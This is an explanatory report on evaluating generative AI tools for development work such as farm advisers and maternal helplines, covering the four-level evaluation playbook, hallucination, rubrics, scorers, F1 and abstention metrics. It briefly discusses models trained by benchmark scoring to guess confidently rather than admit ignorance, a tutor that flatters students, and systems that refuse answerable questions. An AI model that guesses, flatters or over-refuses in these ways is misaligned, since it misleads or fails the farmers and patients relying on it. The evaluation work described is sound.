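# Model-Level Evaluation of Generative AI Tools in International Development

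## What does it mean to ask whether an AI system performs as intended?

Model-level evaluation tests whether an AI tool gives the answers its designers want, for the task, users, language and place they have in mind. In international development, the tools are mostly health helplines, tutors and farm advisers for people in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), and they run on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One of them, FarmerChat, an advisory service from the nonprofit Digital Green, reaches around 1.6 million smallholder farmers in six countries and has logged 16 million interactions, according to the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*.

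The term "model-level evaluation" comes from the Generative AI Evaluation Playbook, a guide published in April 2026 by The Agency Fund, which funds and supports nonprofits; the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank in Washington; and IDinsight, a research and advisory group. It is Level 1 of the playbook's four levels. The name is slightly misleading, because in AI a "model" usually means the trained core of a product, while Level 1 covers everything between the user's message and the reply on the user's phone.

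### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

Generative AI creates new text, images or audio by following patterns in existing data. Most of these tools use a large language model, a kind of generative AI that has learned from huge amounts of text and can write, translate or summarise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "prompt" for any input to such a system. Application developers often use the word only for the standing instructions they write, which the user never sees. Developers can change the model's answers by rewriting those instructions. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of good answers, or add retrieval, which means fetching passages from a chosen collection, such as a ministry's crop manual, and giving them to the model with the question.

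None of this guarantees that the output is true. A language model produces text by predicting likely next words, and a likely sentence can be false. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a falsehood that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

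Part of their explanation is statistical. Imagine a sorting task: given a sentence, decide whether it is valid or an error. Any language model can double as a sorter, because it assigns a probability to every sentence, and one can count the sentences above some threshold as valid and the rest as errors. So where the training data give no basis for sorting a certain kind of sentence, a model cannot reliably generate that kind of sentence either. Kalai and colleagues prove that

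err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of generated text that contains errors, err_sort is the share of sorting mistakes, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous sentences, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. The two subtracted terms are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model is well calibrated.

Models learn to spell because spelling has patterns, but a person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model that hasn't learned the date can only guess among 365. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, one should expect a model that has had only its initial training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

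Later training reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, and Kalai and colleagues blame much of it on tests. Most benchmarks (public, standard sets of questions for comparing models) award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average if it guesses than if it admits it doesn't know, and developers who tune their models to such benchmarks end up with models that guess.

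Many of the facts a farmer in Senegal needs, such as how a local seed variety copes with late rain, are probably more like birthdays than spelling, in that few documents contain them and nobody could work them out from general patterns. Retrieval should help by giving the model the right passage, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, and Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models with search and retrieval.

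OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* begins its advice to developers with another, more mundane difficulty: the same input can produce different outputs. A programmer who checks an ordinary function once can normally expect the same input to give the same result tomorrow, but this is not true of generative AI. The companies that sell the models also keep changing them.

### A chain of components

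The recurring example in The Agency Fund's draft playbook (2025) is an AI agronomist that answers farmers in Senegal who write in Pulaar. The playbook breaks the work into seven steps, only one of which is generating the answer, the part most people picture when they hear "AI". The system checks the farmer's message for malicious intent, translates it from Pulaar into English, retrieves relevant content from a database, retrieves its information about the farmer, generates an answer, checks that the retrieved material supports the answer, and translates the result back into Pulaar.

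The Agency Fund sorts the components into three groups. Pre-processing covers steps taken before the message reaches the language model, such as filtering, transcribing speech, and translation. Context preparation assembles the model's input from the developer's instructions, the processed message, and any additional material, such as earlier conversation or retrieved passages. Post-processing checks the model's answer and may translate it or convert it to speech.

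Suppose the first translation gets the farmer's crop wrong. Retrieval then finds an accurate passage about the wrong crop, the model summarizes it accurately, and the check for support approves the answer because it matches the passage. Every component after the translator has worked properly, but the farmer still gets bad advice. Testing the language model on its own, in English, would not reveal this error.

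Level 1 of the Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) evaluates the AI system, which the accompanying policy brief defines broadly as the full collection of data, models and software that turns inputs into outputs. This fits the distinction proposed in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), where a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, and a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The paper searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between "model" and "system" blurred in many of them. The difference can affect who is legally responsible for an output. The paper cites a Chinese case in which judges held the developer of an app called AlienChat, not the maker of the underlying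 model, responsible for obscene output because components the developer had added drew it out.

The term "model-level" has different meanings in different literatures. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) uses it for tests of the model by itself, and concludes that such tests cannot support claims about a product in use. That conclusion seems consistent with the playbook, whose Level 1 is an evaluation of the system in that paper's terms.

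### Testing a model in general and testing a system for one use

Companies that release language models publish benchmark scores with them, but a development organisation may still need to test the product it builds with a model. *AI Evals*, a guide for engineers and product managers, gives the example of a shop's AI agent for cancelling orders. The shop needs to know whether the agent picks the right order, and whether it waits for the cancellation to go through before telling the customer that the order is cancelled. A high score on a benchmark of graduate-level science is little evidence of either, because the benchmark doesn't test the agent on the shop's systems. The guide recommends using benchmarks to choose a promising model to start from, and then testing the product.

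The risks also depend on how a model is used. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) notes that a hallucination in a general-purpose model might be an invented historical fact, while in a customer-service chatbot it might be an invented refund policy. By extension, in a helpline it might be an invented dose. The institute recommends test questions that resemble the real job. For example, evaluators would test a tool for writing medical notes on summaries of consultations rather than multiple-choice questions. Few such tests are available ready-made because most public benchmarks measure the underlying models, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes. Each organisation therefore has to build its own.

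*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference the components surrounding a model make. It put 401 questions from two public benchmarks to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant through both the ChatGPT website, which ordinary users see, and the API, the programming interface that developers and most evaluators use. On each route, it ran every question three times with web search and three times without, for 4,812 responses in all. The results on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions, were as follows.

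| Route to the model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| API | 88.5% | 80.6% |
| ChatGPT website | 85.9% | 84.4% |

The API was the more accurate route with search off but the less accurate one with search on, so an evaluator who tested only with search off would have missed the reversal. Search is meant to improve answers, but it lowered accuracy on both routes. Random variation does not fully explain the differences between routes, because across the two benchmarks, answers from different routes disagreed 1.14 to 1.30 times as often as answers from the less consistent route disagreed with each other. The sources differed far more than the scores, with only 4% of the web pages cited for a question appearing on both routes.

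The audit has limits as evidence for development tools. It covers one company's model and multiple-choice questions, and the gaps in accuracy are a few percentage points. On the other benchmark, BBQ, which tests for social bias, the difference in accuracy between routes was too small to be statistically clear. But the two routes differ much less from each other than a model on its own differs from the Pulaar adviser, which translates in both directions and uses its own document collection, so it would be surprising if the gap were smaller for the adviser.

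### Four levels, and the argument behind them

A system can give excellent answers that people never read, or read and ignore. The playbook's other three levels cover what happens after the system answers. The table gives the question at each level, with an example for a farm adviser.

| Level | What evaluators ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model (the whole AI system) | Does the system perform as intended? | When a farmer describes a pest in Pulaar, does the reply recommend a treatment that local agronomists would accept? |
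| 2. Product | Do people take it up and keep using it? | Of the farmers who send one question, how many send another a month later? |
| 3. User | Does it change what users think, feel and do? | Do farmers who ask about planting dates then plant at a different time? |
| 4. Impact | Does it improve development outcomes? | Do farmers with the adviser harvest more than similar farmers without it? |

FarmerChat has figures for the first three levels. At Level 1, fine-tuning raised the system's average recall on one crop-advice benchmark (roughly, the share of the correct responses that it produced) from 0.26 to above 0.5. This is real progress, but nearly half of the correct responses may still be missing. At Level 2, dropping a long registration form raised completed sign-ups by 21 percent. At Level 3, about seven in ten users in a Kenyan survey said they had acted on the advice. For Level 4,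 Digital Green is running randomised controlled trials, which assign the tool at random so that later differences between the groups can be attributed to it.

The framework began as an attempt to resolve confusion over the word "evaluation". In software companies, an evaluation is a quick test of a model's output that an engineer might run every day. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* quotes Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that such tests are often all one needs. Development economists use the word for a study, often a randomised trial lasting years, of whether a programme improved people's lives. Because of this confusion, technology teams neglected outcomes, development organisations went straight to trials, and funders did not know what to ask for.

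Measuring outcomes alone can leave evaluators unable to explain their results, because AI systems change. Han Sheng Chia, who leads the Center for Global Development's work on AI, raised the problem of changing systems in its panel discussion *Evaluating AI* (2025). Chia was answering the economists' objection, which has some merit, that if a farm adviser is meant to raise yields, evaluators should measure yields and leave the system's workings to engineers. Suppose an AI tutor teaches well until a small change makes it praise everything a student writes. A trial before the change finds that AI improves learning, and a trial after it finds that AI harms learning. Without a record of how the tutor behaved in each trial, nobody can tell why the results differ. This seems the best argument for Level 1, and it applies even to someone who cares only about Level 4.

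*An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, a post by Abrol, Chia, The Agency Fund's chief executive Temina Madon and three others, proposed the four levels in April 2025. It grew out of watching nonprofits build AI products in an accelerator, a support programme that The Agency Fund runs with OpenAI and CGD. The Agency Fund turned the post into a "living playbook", which it revised in November 2025 with input from IDinsight and CGD.

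The scheme's creators worried that it might fit only the accelerator's members and might not survive academic scrutiny. So in December 2025 the Center for Global Development (CGD) brought 30 experts to London for two days, from fields including computer science, psychology, economics and gender studies. CGD's *The London Convening* reports that the experts marked up the draft beforehand, debated whether the four levels were complete, and sorted the proposed techniques by feasibility and importance. They also backed a "minimum viable evaluation", a minimum standard for each level that even a small organisation should meet. IDinsight meanwhile interviewed organisations building such tools, and *How AI evaluation works in practice* (Fuletra and You, 2026) reports that many of them start with whichever question worries them most rather than working through the levels in order. The playbook came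 out in April 2026 with a policy brief, *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (Chia and Ohlenburg, 2026). IDinsight's *Governing AI* describes how the playbook's publishers have since presented it to governments, implementers and civil society groups at that year's AI for Good summit.

The wording of the Level 1 question changed over time. In April 2025, the question was whether "the AI" behaves the way you want. In November, it was whether "the AI model" produces the desired responses, and in the published version it is whether "the AI system" performs as intended. The November draft already covered the entire Pulaar pipeline, so the last change mostly made the question match the method.

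The playbook records what a group of practitioners and academics agreed on. The policy brief lists 35 contributors, 13 of whom work for one of the three publishers. This is no reason to distrust the advice, much of which is ordinary practice in software companies. But agreement among experts is weaker support than evidence that teams who follow the steps build better tools.

### From an intention to a test

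Whether an AI system performs "as intended" depends on whose intentions are meant. In the April 2025 post, Abrol and colleagues show why this matters with an imagined helpline for pregnant women. The developer has instructed the AI to respond with empathy, give helpful information and pass emergencies to medical staff. A woman writes that her mother-in-law is angry with the couple for moving too far away. The system replies that this does not seem to be a medical concern and invites her to ask about her health.

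Wellbeing is part of this helpline's job, so the ideal, human-written answer offers sympathy and suggests family counselling or a mental health professional. The system's reply scores 67% against that ideal, though it might be exactly right for a strictly medical service. When another woman reports a headache, vomiting and trouble seeing, the system offers to connect her to a nurse and scores 93%. Nobody could have worked out the lower score from the reply alone, because someone first had to decide what the helpline was for and write it down.

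Level 1 turns that decision into a routine. The published version has six steps:

1. Choose a rubric, the short list of qualities that a good answer should have, such as medical accuracy or empathy.
2. Choose metrics, the measurable quantities that stand for each quality.
3. Build a golden dataset, a set of realistic user messages with ideal answers.
4. Score the system's answers against that dataset and study the errors.
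5. Automate the scoring, so that the team can repeat it after every change.
6. Carry out red-teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that make the system fail or cause harm.

Engineers usually lead this work, with support from domain experts (nurses, agronomists, teachers), user researchers and the product owner, the person accountable for what the product should do. The November draft divides the work in more detail. Product owners and domain experts choose the rubric, engineers translate it into metrics, and the product owner approves the metrics. Domain experts write the ideal answers, engineers run and automate the scoring, and the product owner makes sure red-teaming happens. In a small nonprofit, one person may fill several of these roles, and consultants may fill others.

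Domain expertise is the hardest role for an engineering team to cover itself. At Adalat AI, which builds tools to reduce court backlogs, legal experts curate the data that define a good output. Fuletra and You found that without such experts, engineers often cannot tell what to aim for.

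## How is "as intended" turned into criteria that can be scored?

Once a team has decided what its tool is for, it needs numbers it can compare across versions of the tool. The Agency Fund describes a chain from rubric item to metric to scorer to score. In its example, the rubric item "helpful" becomes the metric "answer relevance", and an AI judge (a language model instructed to score another system's answers) gives the reply 4 out of 5.

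Information can be lost at each step from the intended use to the score. For example, advice to spray is relevant to a question about pests, but it doesn't help a farmer who has no sprayer, and nobody could tell that from a relevance score of 4.

Rubrics used in practice are short. Jacaranda Health, whose PROMPTS service gives maternal health advice by text message in Swahili and English, scores answers on medical accuracy, personability and simplicity. Digital Green scores FarmerChat on faithfulness, relevance and accessibility. The Agency Fund recommends about five items at most, because each extra item costs money to score and some items conflict. A concise answer is less complete, for example, and a friendly one may be less direct. The Center for Global Development's policy brief recommends at least two or three items, including at least one safety metric. Neither example rubric has a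 separate safety criterion, though medical accuracy covers part of it.

The right criteria depend on the tool's job. A good tutor often withholds the answer to let the student work it out, so a metric that rewards complete answers would give a good tutor a lower score.

The table shows one plausible way to carry four of these items along the chain. The organisations' own choices may differ.

| Rubric item | Possible metric | Possible scorer |
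|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Average sentence length | A formula |
| Medical accuracy | Share of the facts in a clinician's answer that also appear in the reply | An AI judge, with clinicians checking a sample |
| Personability | Warmth, from 1 to 5 | An AI judge, or women who use the service |
| Faithfulness | Share of the reply's claims that the retrieved documents support | A trained scoring model or an AI judge |

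"Faithfulness" here means sticking to the source documents. The Center for Global Development mentions measuring it by checking for keyword overlap or by testing whether the answer attributes its claims correctly. Neither method checks whether the advice is right, so the Pulaar adviser that mistranslated the farmer's crop would still get full marks for faithfulness.

### Formulas, trained models, AI judges and people

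The Agency Fund's draft rates four kinds of scorer with plus signs. The table shows the number of plus signs, so a higher number means a faster, more accurate or more expensive scorer.

| Scorer | Speed | Accuracy | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap formula | 5 | 2 | 1 | Meaning |
| Trained scoring model | 3 | 3 | 3 | Facts and wording unlike its training data |
| AI judge | 2 | 5 | 5 | Local facts, unless someone supplies them |
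| People | 1 | 5 | 6 | Consistency, since reviewers disagree |

Word-overlap formulas count how many words or phrases an answer shares with an ideal one. The best known is ROUGE, which was designed for summaries. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) shows how it fails with a question about Apollo 11. An answer that puts the landing on Mars shares most of its phrases with the ideal answer, so it outscores a correct answer that uses different words.

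The same thing can happen with a pesticide dose. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026), a study from Digital Green, uses this reference fact: "Spray Imidacloprid 17.8 SL at 0.5 ml per liter of water." If an answer changes 0.5 to 5, the farmer sprays ten times the right dose, but 10 of the 11 words still match, for a score of 91%. A correct rewording, "Mix half a milliliter of Imidacloprid 17.8 SL into each liter of water, then spray," contains only 7 of the 11 words and scores 64%.

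Trained scoring models are designed to compare meanings. Some turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how close the two lists are. "Moon" and "lunar" have similar embeddings, so the correct rewording about Apollo 11 scores well. But two texts can be close in meaning and still differ in a critical figure, and Rudd and colleagues warn that similarity doesn't directly address factual accuracy. Entailment models are better suited to checking facts. They classify a statement as following from the reference, contradicting it or having no bearing on it, and a good one would mark the Mars answer as a contradiction. Whether it would also catch the overdose depends on how well it handles doses and chemical names.

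AI judges are more flexible, because anyone can write their criteria in plain language, including criteria for empathy. But according to Rudd and colleagues, they tend to favour long answers, lists and their own output, and they need supporting material to judge facts that were not in their training data. The draft rates them as accurate as people, which seems too favourable for crops or languages that the training data barely covered. How far to trust them needs separate testing.

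Expert review is slow and expensive, and Google Research adds that it needs careful design to avoid bias and disagreement between raters. The draft probably understates how much more experts cost than AI judges. Singh and colleagues cite SAFE, an automated checker that looks up each claim on the web. It agreed with human annotators 72% of the time and cost a twentieth as much.

The Agency Fund suggests combining expert scoring, formulas and an AI judge. Experts score a sample, and their scores serve as an answer key for adjusting the automated scorers. Engineers then run the formulas, which cost little to run, after every code change, and the AI judge nightly, weekly or before a release.

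### An average can hide a missed emergency

However a team gets its scores, it has to combine them. In the imagined pregnancy helpline from Abrol and colleagues, each reply gets a score out of 5 for relevance, empathy and completeness, and the total is divided by 15. In the table, the first woman is the one with the angry mother-in-law, and the third is the one with the headache. The second asks whether it is normal to be hot and itchy all the time. The system replies that this is uncomfortable but normal for many women, and that she should seek help if it persists. The ideal answer also includes advice to get medical attention if the itching is severe. The last row is a hypothetical variation on the third.

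| Message | Relevance | Empathy | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother-in-law is angry | 4 | 3 | 3 | 67% |
| Hot and itchy | 4 | 5 | 3 | 80% |
| Headache, vomiting, trouble seeing | 5 | 4 | 5 | 93% |
| Same symptoms, but the reply omits the nurse | 5 | 5 | 1 | 73% |

In the last row, the system responds kindly and stays on the subject of the woman's symptoms, but never offers to connect her to a nurse. It fails at the helpline's most important task, yet it scores higher than the clumsy reply about the mother-in-law, which puts nobody in danger.

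If the lowest possible score is 1, a reply with two perfect scores cannot average less than 73%, so a team with a pass mark of 70% would never fail it, however serious its one fault. Averaging over many messages hides the fault further. If a test has 50 messages, 5 of them emergencies, and the system omits the nurse in all 5 but scores 93% on the other 45, its overall score is still 91%.

Giving completeness more weight helps a little. If it counts double, the reply without the nurse falls to 60% and the mother-in-law reply gets 65%, which puts them in the right order. But a system could still make up for missed emergencies by giving kinder or more relevant replies elsewhere.

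Setting a separate pass mark for each metric prevents this. The Center for Global Development asks teams to agree these thresholds with the product and business owners before deployment, but doesn't specify what they should be. A helpline might require the model to offer a nurse in every test emergency, but accept an average empathy score of 80%.

A stricter option is to give credit for a task only if the answer meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, reports results this way for GDP.pdf, a test of reading professional documents. The leading model in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2% of the tasks. Such scores fall quickly as criteria are added. A system that meets each of ten independent criteria 90% of the time meets all ten only 35% of the time. This standard is sensible if any fault ruins the work, but for a helpline it would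 treat a slightly cold reply and a missed emergency as equal failures.

A safety metric also has to be paired with a measure of unnecessary referrals. A helpline could pass the emergency test by sending every woman to a nurse, but this could leave the nurses with no time for emergencies. The team therefore has to measure both the share of emergencies that reached a nurse and the share of women sent to a nurse who had an emergency.

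### Precision, recall and F1

These two shares are called recall and precision, and evaluators can apply them to facts as well as emergencies. They first break the ideal answer and the system's answer into separate statements, and then count the matches:

recall = facts on the experts' list that the answer contains ÷ all facts on the experts' list

precision = claims in the answer that match the experts' list ÷ all claims in the answer

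F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the experts list 8 facts, the system's answer makes 6 claims, and 4 of those claims match facts on the list. Precision is 4/6, or 0.67. Recall is 4/8, or 0.50. F1, which combines the two, is 0.57.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. In Digital Green's study, Llama 3 8B, a small open model, had a precision of 94.2% and a recall of 13.4% because its answers contained very little. The ordinary average of those two scores is about 54%, but the model's F1 is 23.5%.

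Precision measures agreement with the experts' list rather than truth, so the two claims in the example that didn't match may be false, or they may be true statements that the experts left out. Recall counts every fact equally, even though one of the four missing facts could be the dose.

### Digital Green's DG-EVAL

Digital Green built an evaluation called DG-EVAL around these measures. The team grouped real questions from FarmerChat users by similarity, giving priority to the fifth of question types that account for 70% of the traffic. Four agricultural experts helped produce 11,966 validated answers, covering 60 crops in the Indian state of Bihar. Singh and colleagues then split these answers into 110,723 "golden facts", about nine per answer. Each fact is a single piece of advice with the details a farmer needs to act on it, such as how much urea to apply to rice and how many days after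 transplanting.

Matching is based on meaning, so "three weeks after transplanting" matches "21 days after transplanting", but advice to apply urea after transplanting, with no amount or date, doesn't match. Besides precision and recall, DG-EVAL checks for contradictions, such as a different dose or a "do" where the experts wrote "do not". It also scores relevance, specificity (whether the answer names details such as a crop, place, time or quantity) and conversational quality, for which GPT-4o is the judge.

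The study used DG-EVAL to find out whether fine-tuning makes a model a better farm adviser. The researchers trained three models to answer a farmer's question with a list of golden facts. A second model, the "stitching layer", then turns the list into a friendly reply with safety precautions. They kept 1,197 questions out of the training and used them to compare the fine-tuned models with ten unmodified ones. These are some of the results:

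| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, unmodified | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on experts' answers | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, unmodified | 28.5% | 64.9% | 39.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on experts' answers | 51.1% | 52.2% | 51.7% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on a larger, mixed set | 58.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% | 90.9% |
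| Llama 3 8B, unmodified | 13.4% | 94.2% | 23.5% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on experts' answers | 15.1% | 84.3% | 25.6% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, unmodified | 42.1% | 56.2% | 48.2% | 92.6% |

All of these models are old, so the table is better evidence about fine-tuning than about how a current model would perform in Bihar. Fine-tuning nearly doubled the recall of both OpenAI models but barely changed Llama's. It also let the team use a cheaper model, because the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini beat the unmodified GPT-4 by 14.5 points of F1 at 15% of the cost.

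The gain that the Center for Global Development reports for FarmerChat appears to be GPT-4o mini's, but it may not apply to the answers farmers received. Singh and colleagues write that the live service used retrieval, which their study didn't compare with fine-tuning.

The price of the higher recall was lower precision. For a question with nine expert facts, the unmodified GPT-4o mini would make roughly 3.7 claims, of which 2.4 match. The fine-tuned version would make about 8.5, of which 4.5 match. So the farmer gets about twice as many of the experts' facts, and three times as many claims that the experts didn't make. (A footnote in the study puts the growth in claims per answer much lower, at about 40%, which would still nearly double the unmatched ones.)

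Singh and colleagues consider this trade acceptable, because leaving out a precaution or a dose is riskier than adding a slightly imprecise recommendation. That is plausible if the additions are harmless, and less so if they include doses. One can test how much the conclusion depends on this judgement with a more general formula, F-beta:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

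Setting β to 1 gives F1, and setting it to 0.5 puts more weight on precision. With β at 0.5, the unmodified GPT-4o mini scores 49.8% and the fine-tuned one 52.7%, a gap of 3 points instead of 15.

The contradiction check relates more directly to harm. On 200 questions about pesticides, the models that combined fine-tuning and stitching contradicted the experts 1.4% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the unmodified models. That is a difference of about three contradictions versus six, so the researchers are right to call the result preliminary.

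More training data didn't always help. The team added synthetic material, including text that language models had generated or assembled from documents and video transcripts. With 12,000 expert-reviewed examples, GPT-4o mini's F1 was 51.8%. With 42,000 mixed examples it fell to 45.5%, and with 62,000 to 33.0%, worse than with no fine-tuning. With 130,000 it recovered to 52.7%. The researchers suspect that the middle-sized sets had enough noisy data to pull the model away from the experts' answers, but not enough for the errors to cancel out. A team that added data without rerunning the evaluation could have made its adviser worse without knowing it.

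Scores also differed widely between crops and topics, which the averages don't show. For the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, average F1 was 58.5% on maize, 54.5% on rice, 52.1% on wheat and 47.1% on vegetables. By topic, it was highest for irrigation, at 61.1%, and lowest for harvest timing, at 44.6%. The lowest score for any combination of crop and topic was 22.7%, for when to harvest vegetables. The researchers attribute this to limited training data for vegetables and to harvest dates that depend on the variety, the weather and the market, which a fixed list of facts can't capture well. The breakdown uses 211 questions across 19 combinations, or about 11 each, so it is more useful for deciding what to investigate next than for measuring the exact size of the gaps.

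### When "I don't know" is the better answer

On the question of when to harvest a vegetable, an adviser gets zero recall whether it answers "I don't know," which makes no claims, or invents a date. Accuracy, the share of questions a system gets right, also scores the two answers the same, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this flaw trains models to guess.

Consider two helplines that each receive 100 questions:

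| | Right | Wrong | Declines to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline A | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| Helpline B | 70 | 3 | 27 |

Helpline A is more accurate, but it misleads 18 people where Helpline B misleads 3. A team that tracked only accuracy would choose A.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed a benchmark for Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, that separates these cases. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. For the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis reports three numbers. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right, which also include partial answers and refusals. The net score, which runs from −100 to 100, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Helpline A would have a hallucination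 rate of 90% and a net score of 62, and Helpline B would have 10% and 67.

In the autumn 2026 results, models ranked very differently on accuracy and hallucination rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Neither is among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, which are two versions of Google's Gemini 4, at 4% each, and LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, at 8%. A model that small is unlikely to contain more knowledge than Claude Fable 5.2, but it can get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer more often.

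Claude Fable 5.2 also had the highest net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its definition implies, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

The two abilities can also change separately. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate had dropped from 92% to 51% but accuracy had risen only modestly, so most of the improvement must have come from declining to answer more often. Models in general have also improved since the benchmark's launch in November 2025, when Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that all but three were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

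The penalty for a wrong answer determines how cautious a system should be. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. A system that is right with probability p should answer only if p is greater than λ ÷ (1 + λ). The net score sets λ at 1, so a system should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold might be adequate for a question about which month to plant maize. For a question about a drug dose in pregnancy, a team might decide that a wrong answer should lose 9 points, and then the system should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. The penalty can be harsher still, as in Artificial Analysis's version of a benchmark for legal work, which gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other criterion.

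A system can also be too cautious. A farmer who is told "I don't know" has to look for the answer elsewhere and may not find it. Rudd and colleagues point out that an instruction to admit ignorance can make a system decline to answer even when it has been given the right document. They suggest two sets of test questions. The first asks about things that don't exist, to measure how often the system makes something up. The second contains questions the system should be able to answer, to measure how often it declines. For a farm advice tool, the first set might ask about an invented seed variety and the second about the most common maize pest in the ministry's manual.

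### Does the metric measure what its name promises?

The term "hallucination rate" is a little misleading. A system that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and gets the last one wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never declined to answer. The number is useful, but a funder who saw only the name would probably misread it.

Researchers who design tests call this a problem of construct validity. The construct is the quality we want to measure, such as safety or helpfulness, and a metric is valid to the extent that it measures that quality rather than something that often occurs alongside it.

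Singh and colleagues scored the same two models with three evaluations. FActScore checks each claim against Wikipedia, and RAGAS checks whether the answer is faithful to retrieved documents. Scores on both fell after fine-tuning, while the F1 from DG-EVAL rose.

| Evaluation | Compares the answer with | GPT-4o mini, unmodified | GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Wikipedia | 0.72 | 0.68 |
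| RAGAS | Retrieved documents | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| DG-EVAL (F1) | Experts' facts | 37.2% | 51.8% |

The researchers attribute this to Wikipedia having little on farming in Bihar, and to the difference between agreeing with retrieved documents and agreeing with experts. They conclude that a specialised field needs its own reference answers. This is probably right, but the table is weaker evidence for it than it looks. FActScore mainly measures precision, and DG-EVAL's own precision also fell, from 64.3% to 53.3%. In both evaluations, a smaller share of the fine-tuned model's claims had support. FActScore misses the improvement in recall, which is what Digital Green was after.

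Better evidence that F1 tracks quality is that experts, whose judgement it is meant to approximate, mostly agreed with it. Four agronomists compared pairs of answers to 308 questions without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the fine-tuned model's answer 66% of the time. Only one expert saw each pair, and nobody could choose "no preference", so the margin might be smaller in a stricter test. The experts may also have simply preferred longer, more detailed answers.

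The study's safety score is harder to defend. With the best stitching model, it rose from 3.44 to 4.10 out of 5. The AI judge's instructions for "safety and credibility" are to check whether an answer includes precautions, uses general chemical categories rather than brand names, and refers the farmer to local experts. They don't require the judge to check the dose against the experts' facts, so an answer that recommended ten times the right amount of pesticide could score well if it also reminded the farmer to wear gloves. The contradiction check is closer to what most people mean by safety, and its evidence was three cases against six.

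Breaking broad qualities into narrow questions, as Google Research does for health models, makes this sort of mismatch easier to spot. To judge whether a reply to the woman with the headache is safe, a team can ask a scorer whether it recognises the symptoms as a possible danger sign and whether it offers a nurse immediately. A clinician can say what is missing from these questions, which is much harder with a safety score of 4 out of 5.

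Before relying on a metric, teams can also test it by taking ten ideal answers, damaging each in one way that matters, such as moving a decimal point in a dose or deleting the mention of a nurse, and scoring both versions. If the damaged answers score about as well as the originals, the metric isn't measuring what the team cares about. After launch, Rudd and colleagues recommend comparing scores with users' satisfaction. If scores are high but users are unhappy, they take this as a sign that the test questions don't resemble real use, but the metric could equally be at fault.

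## Where do the test questions and ideal answers come from?

A test score is useful only if the test questions resemble the ones that users will send. The Center for Global Development asks even small organisations to have a golden dataset of at least 30 to 50 questions with ideal answers that represent the tool's main kinds of conversation, though a set this small cannot give a precise score.

### Past messages, experts and public data

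An organisation that already runs a helpline can take questions from its records, often with the answers its staff gave. No other source is as realistic, but it includes only people who already use the service. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five AI farm advisers from Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, built under the AIEP Initiative, which the Gates Foundation funded and the German development agency GIZ ran. In a survey of more than 800 farmers, 30% had a university, polytechnic or other higher degree, which is above the average for smallholders. A third said the advice was not easy to understand, and farmers with less schooling were more likely to say so. If the survey reflects who uses the advisers, a test built from their logs would contain too few questions from farmers with less schooling, whom the advisers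 serve worst.

The recorded answers may not be ideal either. Staff might have been rushed or mistaken, so an expert still has to check them.

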